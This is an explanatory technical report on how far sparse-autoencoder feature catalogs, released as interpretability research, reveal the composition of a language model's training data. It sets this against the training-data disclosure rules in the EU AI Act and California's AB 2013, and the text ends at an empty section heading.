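# Inferring a Model's Training Data Composition from Its Published Interpretability Features

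## What interpretability releases contain and what counts as training data composition

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training text runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the composition of that text strongly affects which languages the model handles, how well it writes code and which facts it learns. Few commercial developers publish that composition, but several publish interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained model. This research often produces a feature catalog, a list of internal patterns that can run to millions of entries, each with a short label and some passages of text that activate the pattern.

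Suppose a developer keeps its data recipe secret but publishes such a catalog, and a reader finds forty entries for Python error messages, one for Yoruba greetings and none for Icelandic. The developer may have trained the model on a lot of Python and hardly any Icelandic. Or the researchers who built the catalog may have searched for features using a lot of Python text and no Icelandic. What the reader can learn about the recipe depends on how the researchers made the catalog.

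### From activations to features

When a model processes a passage, it computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights are numbers fixed by training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. In both models, the list at each layer has 2,880 entries.

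Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each tend to stand for one recognizable concept or pattern.

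The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. The full set of features that one autoencoder has learned is its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Let $x$ be the activations at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers that the researchers first rescale so that its average squared length is $D$. Let $F$ be the number of features. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

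$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector of $D$ learned numbers, one such vector for each feature, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The maximum, a function known as ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. A feature is off unless $x$ points far enough along $e_i$ to overcome the offset. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activations:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

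The vector $c$ is another learned offset, and $d_i$, also a vector of $D$ learned numbers, is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, |x-\hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} |d_i|\, f_i(x) \right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and $\lambda$ (5 in the Sonnet work) sets its strength. The factor $|d_i|$, the length of the feature's direction, stops the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the activations on which the researchers train the autoencoder. Shu and colleagues describe another version, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

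Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss as much as a third of the model's activity at that layer. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live features in the largest dictionary. A feature for a rare language could count as dead just because the sample contained no text in that language.

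### How researchers make a catalog

A dictionary is only a set of vectors. To turn it into a catalog, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the autoencoder, record each feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values, called the feature's top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues picked the examples they displayed from the top 20 inputs for each feature in the autoencoder's own dataset.

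A person or another language model then reads the examples and writes a label. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in its older model GPT-2, and researchers have since applied the method to features. Some also check the labels. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, use a rubric to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations matched the labels closely, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had chosen those four features because their meanings were clear, so the result is not an average over the dictionary.

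The rubric measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Using a feature catalog to count how often concepts occur requires both. If a feature labeled "Icelandic" is inactive on half of all Icelandic text, its activation count will understate the amount of Icelandic in a collection by half.

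Two other common kinds of release are circuit studies and crosscoders. A circuit study describes how features interact to produce an output. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once so that researchers can tell which features the models share and which occur in only one.

### Two bodies of text

Every catalog depends on two bodies of text. The model's training text is what the developer trained the language model on. The dictionary's training text is what researchers run through the finished model to train the autoencoder. The two may overlap, or one may be a sample of the other, but the method does not require any overlap.

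The loss formula shows how the model's training text and the dictionary's training text each affect the dictionary. In the formula, $t$ is a passage and $A(t)$ is the activations that the model produces on it. The model's training text affects the dictionary only by shaping the model's weights, which determine the function $A$. The dictionary's training text supplies the passages $t$ over which the average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken. Changing these passages therefore changes the dictionary, even though the model stays the same.

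Readers are most likely to make mistakes when interpreting top-activating examples. Several of the passages that Templeton and colleagues print for a brain-sciences feature carry usernames and look like posts from a discussion forum. These passages show that such posts were in the text the researchers ran through Claude after training. Anthropic may also have trained Claude on that forum, but a reader cannot determine this from the examples.

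Counts have the same weakness. If a model's training text was 10% code and a dictionary's was 30%, features for code would be active on something like 30% of the dictionary's tokens. Devoting features to code would also reduce the autoencoder's loss more, because code would weigh more heavily in the average it minimizes. A reader who used either the activation frequency or the number of code features to estimate the share of code in the model's training text would get a figure nearer 30% than 10%.

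Some evidence does come from the model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary on text alone. The model must therefore have learned the link between word and image in its own training. This inference about the training data is sound but adds almost nothing, since Anthropic sold Claude 3 Sonnet as a model that reads images.

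Some patterns in the activations come from the input tokens rather than from training, and these appear even in a network with random weights. A careful study therefore includes a null model, such as a random network of the same shape, to show what results the method gives when there is no trace of training data to find.

### Five things one might want to infer

"Composition" covers several different facts, and a method that recovers one may be useless for another. For facts that are proportions, the object of interest is the data mixture. If the model processed $n_k$ tokens from source $k$ during training, the share of that source is

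$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where the sum runs over all sources and repeats count each time. The repeats matter because a developer may pass an encyclopedia through training several times and use only a fraction of the web pages on its disks. The shares in storage and the shares in training can then differ widely.

The language mix is the share $p_k$ of the training data in each language. A correct answer must give these shares with a stated error and be more accurate than a guess based only on the fact that English dominates the web. It must also specify the unit, since a sentence in Yoruba can take many more tokens than its English translation. A reliable ranking of languages would be a weaker result but still useful.

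The code share is a single number, and the difficulty is mostly in deciding what counts as code. Web pages contain markup, and manuals mix prose with code snippets, so an estimate of 15% means little without a definition of code.

For licensed or proprietary corpora, the question is whether the training data included a named collection, such as a newspaper's paid archive. Evidence from a model can't show that the developer had a license, because an article's words are the same whether the developer bought them, scraped them or picked them up from a site that quoted them. At most, it can show that the model learned from text available only in the closed collection, and even then the developer might have obtained the text without paying.

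Synthetic data is text that a language model wrote. Developers now admit to using it, so finding only that a model was trained on some is of little value. A useful inference would estimate its share of the training data or identify the model that wrote it. It would also distinguish deliberate use from accident. The web has been filling with chatbot output since late 2022, so a new model can reproduce ChatGPT's mannerisms even if its developer generated no synthetic data.

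Memorization concerns individual documents. Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training text, and data extraction gets a model to reproduce passages of that text. A correct answer identifies the document, with a low rate of false alarms on similar documents that the developer did not use. A long verbatim passage is strong evidence unless it is widely quoted. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, its training text included some copy of the speech, but nobody can tell which document it came from.

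Checking any of these answers requires knowing the actual composition of the training data. In practice, that means testing methods on models whose developers have published the training text, then judging how far the results carry over to models whose developers have not.

### Three observers

A release adds whatever an observer can infer with it that they could not have inferred without it at similar effort, so what it adds depends on what the observer could already do.

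Readers with the least access have only the feature catalog, which contains labels, examples and perhaps activation frequencies. The developer's public statements about training data contain little detail, so almost any reliable inference from the catalog would add to what these readers know. However, they cannot test their inferences, for example by running a passage of Icelandic through the model and checking whether any feature activates.

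An observer who can query the model as well as read its feature catalog can gather more evidence about the training data. They can test the model in different languages, collect its output and prompt it for passages from particular books. Published test scores also provide evidence. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba on a translated exam of general knowledge. These scores suggest that the training text contained much less Yoruba than French, but they don't show what share of the text either language made up. The catalog helps this observer only if it reveals something that querying does not, or suggests questions that nobody had thought to ask.

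The observer with the most access has both the model's weights and the dictionary. Researchers have been in this position with several open models, and Shu and colleagues mention dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. This observer can run any text, compare features against a null model and train a new dictionary on text of their own choosing, so a published dictionary mainly saves them computing time. A dictionary depends on the weights, the text it was trained on and some random choices, so an observer who already has the weights can learn something new about the model's training data only through that text. This is possible only if the developer drew the text from its secret training data rather than a public collection. The dictionary could then reveal facts about the data that the observer would struggle to get from the weights.

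### What developers withhold and what they disclose

The most common reason developers keep training data secret is competition. In a lawsuit, Elon Musk's xAI called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Another reason is copyright, because a list of sources helps anyone preparing to sue.

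Developers usually describe their training data in a sentence or two. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that the larger model has 116.83 billion parameters and that training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It describes the data as a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". It adds that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2024. It doesn't name any data sources or give the proportions of different kinds of data.

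Two laws now require somewhat more. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, while older models generally have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the EU AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026.

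The template was not meant to reveal how developers mix their training data. In a presentation on its design, the EU AI Office (2025) stressed that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band spans a factor of ten thousand, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places that model in the top band, above 10 trillion, and names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Asked whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and mentioned broad partnerships.

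Compliance is patchy. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Ireland, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that in the lab's view need one but appear to have none. The 46 include the gpt-oss models, which came out three days after the duty began. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while a few small developers with open data, such as Pleias, earn top marks. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

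California's training data documentation law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve points. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup reads the change as a concession that detailed disclosures could let competitors infer exactly what data a model was trained on. The first filings were general, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets.

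xAI's suit asks the courts to strike the law down as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a federal judge refused in March to block enforcement against the company, that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to disclose remains in force. In its reply brief xAI argued that competitors could learn which data to gather from an incomplete list of its sources. If that is right, a feature catalog that gave away the same facts would be worth a competitor's time.

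For the five targets, the two laws currently yield the following. Synthetic data is where OpenAI's filing is most specific.

| Target | What California requires | What OpenAI discloses for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Language mix | No item on languages | Strong English coverage, substantial coverage of EU official languages; no shares |
| Code share | Only the general characteristics of the data | Source code is included; no share |
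| Licensed or proprietary corpora | Sources or owners of datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | Partnerships and private datasets, with no partner named |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Yes, from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialized models; no amounts |
| Memorized documents | No item on individual documents | Nothing on individual documents |

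## How often a concept must appear before it gets a feature

If a concept gets a feature only if it is common in the training text, a feature catalog could be used to infer some of the training data shares that developers don't disclose. Templeton and colleagues tested something close to this in Claude 3 Sonnet by comparing which concepts had features with how often each concept's name occurs in text.

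### The feature-completeness study

The study used all three Sonnet dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The researchers picked four families of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They favored concepts with unambiguous one-word names, ranging from common to very rare.

To decide whether a concept had a feature, the researchers ran a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", through Sonnet and took the five features most active on the last token. They had Sonnet describe what each feature responds to, and a person then judged whether any description singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as its most important part. Under this fairly strict standard, a description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one with "especially" Feynman barely did.

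To measure how often each name appeared, they searched a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text, counting a name only when it had a space on either side. This is crude, since it counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses a name followed by a comma.

Elements almost always had a feature if their names occur often in the text, and lacked one if their names occur rarely or never. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the cutoff was similar in all four families. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The probability of a feature rose gradually, along an S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of the frequency. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features made the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide.

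By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the autoencoder's training text to be learned, the amount of text must also grow in proportion to the number of features.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

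### Which text sets the threshold

The researchers could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depended on its frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the dictionaries' training text, because the two mixtures were very similar. This is the study's most important caveat for anyone trying to infer Sonnet's training data.

Theory points to the dictionary's text. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the autoencoder as having a fixed budget of features to allocate. Suppose that concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of the tokens. Without a feature for it, the autoencoder incurs an error of 1 each time the concept appears. With a feature, it incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is here less than 1. The average saving from that feature is

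$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

An autoencoder with room for $N$ features therefore does best when it has one feature for each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. The $p_i$ are frequencies in the text used to train the autoencoder, not the text used to train the model.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few basic features from a fixed set. They prove that, under this assumption and with a suitable sparsity setting, a dictionary of limited size approximately recovers the features most prevalent in its training text. A larger dictionary also recovers rarer ones.

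Experiments that change the dictionary's training text but not the model are consistent with the theory. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a preliminary test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary with 34 million features had few specific to one narrow safety topic. When the researchers added synthetic text on that topic to the dictionary's training mix, without changing Sonnet, they got more detailed features for the topic.

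The effect can cover a whole language. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages. On Russian text, its reconstructions explained only 45.5% of the variance in the model's activations. Training 1,024 extra features on what the dictionary had missed in Russian raised the figure to 72.5%. A reader who had seen only the original dictionary might have concluded that Qwen knew little Russian. The gain was much smaller for a public dictionary of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 65.7% to 71.3%, so the size of this error varies between dictionaries.

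Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five collections of text and found that any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may differ for chatbots. Some of the mismatch would occur even with identical text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of one large dictionary's features recurred under a different random seed.

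### Working backwards from a feature

Suppose, all the same, that the threshold carries over to the model's training text, and that this text has 10 trillion tokens, the start of the top size band in the EU template. A concept at the threshold of the largest Sonnet dictionary would then have

$$10^{13} \times \frac{1}{1.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 830{,}000$$

mentions. The same calculation for all three dictionaries, using the shares of dead features that Templeton and colleagues report, gives the following.

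| Dictionary | Live features | Mentions at the threshold in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million features | 1.0 million | 9.7 million |
| About 4 million features | 2.7 million | 3.7 million |
| About 34 million features | 12 million | 830,000 |

The true thresholds are slightly lower, because a concept has an even chance of getting a feature at a frequency a little below one over the number of live features. That chance also rises gradually with frequency, so some concepts below the threshold have features. The 830,000 figure is therefore a rough scale and not a guaranteed minimum.

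The calculation is also not very informative. Many topics on the public web would reach 830,000 mentions in a corpus of that size, so a feature for one of them would be unsurprising. Nor does a feature set an upper limit on the number of mentions, since a concept with a thousand times as many may also have just one feature. The calculation is useless for individual documents because most appear in a training set once or a few times, and even a dictionary with a billion live features would have a threshold of about 10,000 mentions.

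The inferred count depends heavily on the assumption that the threshold carries over. If a concept is ten times as common in the dictionary's text as in the model's, the count falls from 830,000 to 83,000. Without information about the dictionary's text, the only safe conclusion is that the concept appeared in the model's training data often enough for the model to represent it.

### What a missing feature shows

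A model can learn to represent a concept from far fewer appearances than the concept needs to get a feature. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts that pair a subject with an object, such as a country and its largest city. They used models with public training data so they could count how often the two terms occurred together. For each type of fact, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal representation of the subject to its representation of the object. They tested the map by using it to change the model's answer from one object to another.

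For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the maps worked in over 90% of cases once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training text. The count was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It did not matter when in training the model had seen the pairs. The comparison with 830,000 is loose, because these are absolute counts for types of fact, whereas the dictionary threshold is a rate per token for single features. But 830,000 is at least 200 times as large as any of these counts, so there could be a great many concepts that a model represents well and a dictionary omits.

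A model can answer correctly without a clean linear representation. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, although the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. A star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the model's training text.

A missing feature could therefore mean that the developer's data lacked the concept, but it could also mean that the dictionary was too small, that its training text lacked the concept, or that the search missed the feature. Templeton and colleagues looked at only the five strongest features on one token and relied on machine-written descriptions, so they would have counted a feature as absent if it ranked sixth or had a vague description. When they asked the model about the boroughs with no matching feature, its answers showed that it had learned about them. An observer with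 access to the model can usually settle the matter the same way.

### Dictionaries for rare concepts

Researchers can lower the threshold for a chosen subject without building a larger dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a dictionary of 16,384 features that had been trained for Google's Gemma 2B on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They used a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText, then trained the dictionary on that text for 1,000 more steps.

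To test coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes as the model's next word, then checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on any list. The specialized dictionary covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens than a copy given extra training on all of OpenWebText. In a separate test on professional biographies, with a smaller model, a specialized dictionary had 908 active features, while the general one had 602. Both dictionaries were the same size and described the same model, so the extra 306 features can't be evidence about that model's training data.

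Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. To stop common concepts from dominating, they replaced the average loss over $n$ data points, with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, by

$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t\,\ell_j}\right)$$

This is nearly the ordinary average when $t$ is close to zero, but it approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows, so a badly reconstructed concept can dominate training however rare it is. Dictionaries trained this way covered still more of the rare tokens. However, the link between a concept's frequency and whether it gets a feature weakens, because the reduction in loss from a feature is no longer proportional to $p_i$.

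An observer with the weights can use a specialized dictionary to find out whether a model has learned Icelandic grammar, for example, but it is a poor way to estimate how much Icelandic text the developer used. A reader who has only a published catalog would need to know whether its makers had specialized it, since a dense cluster of features on one subject may reflect what the researchers wanted to study.

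### When counting features would recover a mixture

We can infer little about the composition of the training data from a single feature, but we might infer more from a whole catalog of features. The calculation below, which does not come from a published study, illustrates when we could.

It relies on Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the frequency of the item at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-s}$, with $s$ often near 1. Suppose that concepts in every language follow this law with the same exponent $s$ and the same constant $C$. If language $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the text, its concept at rank $r$ has an overall frequency of

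$$p_k\, C\, r^{-s}$$

Suppose also that a concept gets exactly one feature if its frequency is at least $\tau$, and none otherwise. The number of features for language $k$ is the highest rank that still meets this condition:

$$n_k = \left(\frac{p_k\, C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

The count grows as $p_k^{1/s}$. For two languages $a$ and $b$, the constants cancel:

$$\frac{n_a}{n_b} = \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{1/s}$$

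The feature counts have the same proportions as the text only at $s = 1$, where a 90/10 mix gives 9 features to 1. The last column of this table shows the share of text a reader would infer by assuming it equals the share of features.

| Exponent $s$ | Features in the larger language for each one in the smaller | Inferred share of the smaller language (true share 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 47 | 2.1% |
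| 0.74 | 19 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 13.8% |

A reader who knew $s$ could correct for it by raising the ratio of counts to the power $s$, but the evidence on $s$ is mixed. If a dictionary with $N$ live features covers the $N$ most frequent concepts, its threshold should fall as $N^{-s}$. The threshold in the Sonnet study fell roughly as $1/N$, which suggests that $s$ is near 1. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law but call it speculative.

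Michaud and colleagues measured this more directly. They ranked the features of two Gemma 2 dictionaries by how often each one activates, and found that the activation rate falls as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. They warn that these rates may not match the frequencies of the underlying concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, uses a Zipf distribution by default, as an assumption rather than a measured result.

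If a reader counts 9 features in one language for every 1 in another, exponents between 0.57 and 1.2 give text ratios between 3.5 to 1 and 14 to 1, so the smaller language's share could be anywhere from 7% to 22%. These are shares of the dictionary's training text, not necessarily of the model's.

### What breaks the count

The calculation assumes that each concept has its own feature in each language, but many features are shared across languages. Templeton and colleagues ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Sonnet in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. The same Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation every time.

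Feature sharing distorts the estimate most for the smaller language. In the 90/10 mix at $s = 1$, the larger language has 900,000 features and the smaller has 100,000. If 60% of the smaller language's concepts share features with the larger one, only 40,000 features belong to the smaller language alone. A reader who credits the shared features to the larger language gets a ratio of 22.5 to 1 and infers a share of about 4%, less than half the true figure. Sharing also makes the threshold less clear, because a concept that is too rare in Icelandic to get its own feature may still have one that English text also activates.

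Feature splitting is the opposite problem, in which one concept has many features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, observed it in a small one-layer model. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 features had many more. In Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest of three dictionaries split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

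The Sonnet dictionaries suggest that concepts split into more features at different rates as a dictionary grows, so the ratio of feature counts between two languages or subjects can change with dictionary size. The two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, and the researchers found no counterpart to that group in the smallest dictionary. The ratio of San Francisco features to earthquake features therefore depends on which dictionary is used.

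Splitting could in principle use up most of a dictionary. Some concepts vary continuously, so they occupy a curve or surface in the model's activity instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can then keep reducing its loss slightly by covering that curve or surface with more narrow features. When Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common concept behaves this way, an autoencoder with 100 million features found just 3 million distinct concepts.

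They leave open whether real dictionaries suffer from this. When they also let the strength of the concept vary, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped after about two features per dimension. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, having found that about 70% of the features in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. They also found broad features that became harder to find as dictionaries grew, then returned at still larger sizes. If that holds for chatbots, splitting is less of an obstacle in very large dictionaries, though a count would still mix broad features with their narrower versions.

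Dead features are a problem mainly for rare concepts. The sample that Templeton and colleagues used to identify them, 10 million tokens, is short compared with the largest dictionary's threshold of one in 12 million. A feature that activates once per 12 million tokens, at random, has a chance of

$$e^{-10/12} \approx 0.43$$

of staying silent through the whole sample. Some of the features counted as dead may thus stand for real but rare concepts. Under the Zipf assumptions, this removes the same fraction of features from every language as long as the sample has the same language mix as the dictionary's training text. If the sample is mostly English, Icelandic loses more.

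Some concepts have no feature of their own because the model can represent them by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify with a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. Similarly, if a model represented each Icelandic word with one feature for Icelandic and another, shared across languages, for the word's meaning, a catalog might contain a single Icelandic feature no matter how much Icelandic the model was trained on.

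### Measures finer than a count

How often a feature activates is more informative than whether it exists. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and activates on 0.02% of tokens. They concluded that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile, a public text collection, is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal, and that the Pile leans heavily towards science. The inference is good because they knew the model was trained on the Pile. With a commercial model, the same calculation would describe whatever text the researchers used to measure the feature.

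Merullo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the model's representations directly. They trained a statistical model on OLMo-7B to predict how often a term occurs in the training text from the quality of the linear maps described earlier, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates for the objects of facts were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's accuracy and confidence in its answers. When they trained on GPT-J and applied the result to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%.

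An outsider with the model's weights could use the method even if the developer had not published a dictionary of features. Its individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the researchers predicted 5,826 occurrences using the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 using the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

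## Dictionaries trained on models whose training text is known

Researchers have trained many dictionaries on open models with documented training text. Most of that work had other aims, but several results are relevant to whether a dictionary reveals what the model was trained on.

### A model trained only on Jane Austen

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, asked whether a dictionary could uncover the themes of a model's training text. They trained a 12-layer GPT-style model only on seven works by Jane Austen, about 936,000 tokens. The model is weak. Its perplexity is about 90, which means its next-token predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 90 equally likely tokens. Its sentences sound like Austen but often make no sense.

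They then fed the same works to the finished model, sentence by sentence, and trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features each, one on layer 6 and one on layer 12. To label the features, they collected 318 sentences and sorted them into 11 themes: female, male, marriage, wealth, love, emotion, duty, family, reputation, society and class. They labeled a feature with a theme if at least four of its ten most activating sentences came from that theme.

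The top ten sentences for the clearest feature, in layer 12, were all about men. Other high-ranking features stood for women, marriage, wealth and emotion, and several marriage features also responded to wealth. No high-ranking feature stood for society, class, family or reputation, although Mahran and Simbeck consider these themes prominent in the novels.

Some of these labels could be due to chance. If the themes had equal numbers of sentences and each feature's top ten were drawn at random, about 9% of features would still get a label, and about 0.9%, or nine of the 1,000 features considered, would have five or more sentences from one theme. Four of the six best features in layer 6 scored exactly five, so they are weak evidence, but a score of ten out of ten is far higher than chance would explain.

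A bigger problem is that Mahran and Simbeck knew the answer in advance. They chose themes that any reader of Austen would expect, so they could not have found a theme missing from their list. They also treat opposite outcomes as successes. They say the link between marriage and wealth reflects the novels, and so does the near-absence of class, because Austen tends to treat class through money. A harder test would be to give the dictionary to someone who didn't know what the model was trained on.

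The design also can't separate the effect of the model's training text from that of the dictionary's, because both consist of the same novels. Any model that processes Austen's sentences will produce activations that depend on words like "she" and "Mr", and a dictionary trained on those activations will probably have features for them. Mahran and Simbeck report no comparison with a model that wasn't trained on Austen. They could have run the novels through the public GPT-2, or through their own model before training. Without that comparison, the "male" feature may show only that the dictionary's text contains many sentences about men.

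### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained dictionaries on the normal model and on versions that had learned little or nothing. One version was the model before its first training step. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

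They took 100 features from each dictionary and had a language model label each one. The language model then read passages with some words marked and judged, from the label, whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

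A further control suggests that the readable features in a random network come from its token vectors. Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "court" had unrelated vectors. Scores fell to near chance. A random network normally gives a token the same starting vector each time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a dictionary to find it.

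The features of random models do differ in one respect, which is how closely each is tied to particular tokens. Let $a_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top-activating examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_v a_v \log a_v$$

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to stay low, so their features responded to one or a few tokens however deep the layer.

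A readable feature may therefore reflect only the dictionary's training text, not the model's. Heap and colleagues trained their dictionaries on RedPajama, another public text collection. A Pythia model with random weights has no training text, yet its catalog would contain readable entries illustrated with RedPajama passages. If a commercial catalog has an entry for the word "plaintiff", illustrated with court opinions, an untrained network could have produced the same entry from the same opinions.

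A feature that responds to one idea in many words is better evidence, because nothing in a random network would make it treat "plaintiff" and its Spanish translation alike. A reader could discard the features with low entropy and study the rest. This filter is crude because entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, as Heap and colleagues say, and because a model may have learned a great deal about a word that has its own single-token feature. A better test is to compare the catalog with one made from a random-weight copy of the model, but for a commercial model only the developer can do that.

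### Dictionaries with random parts

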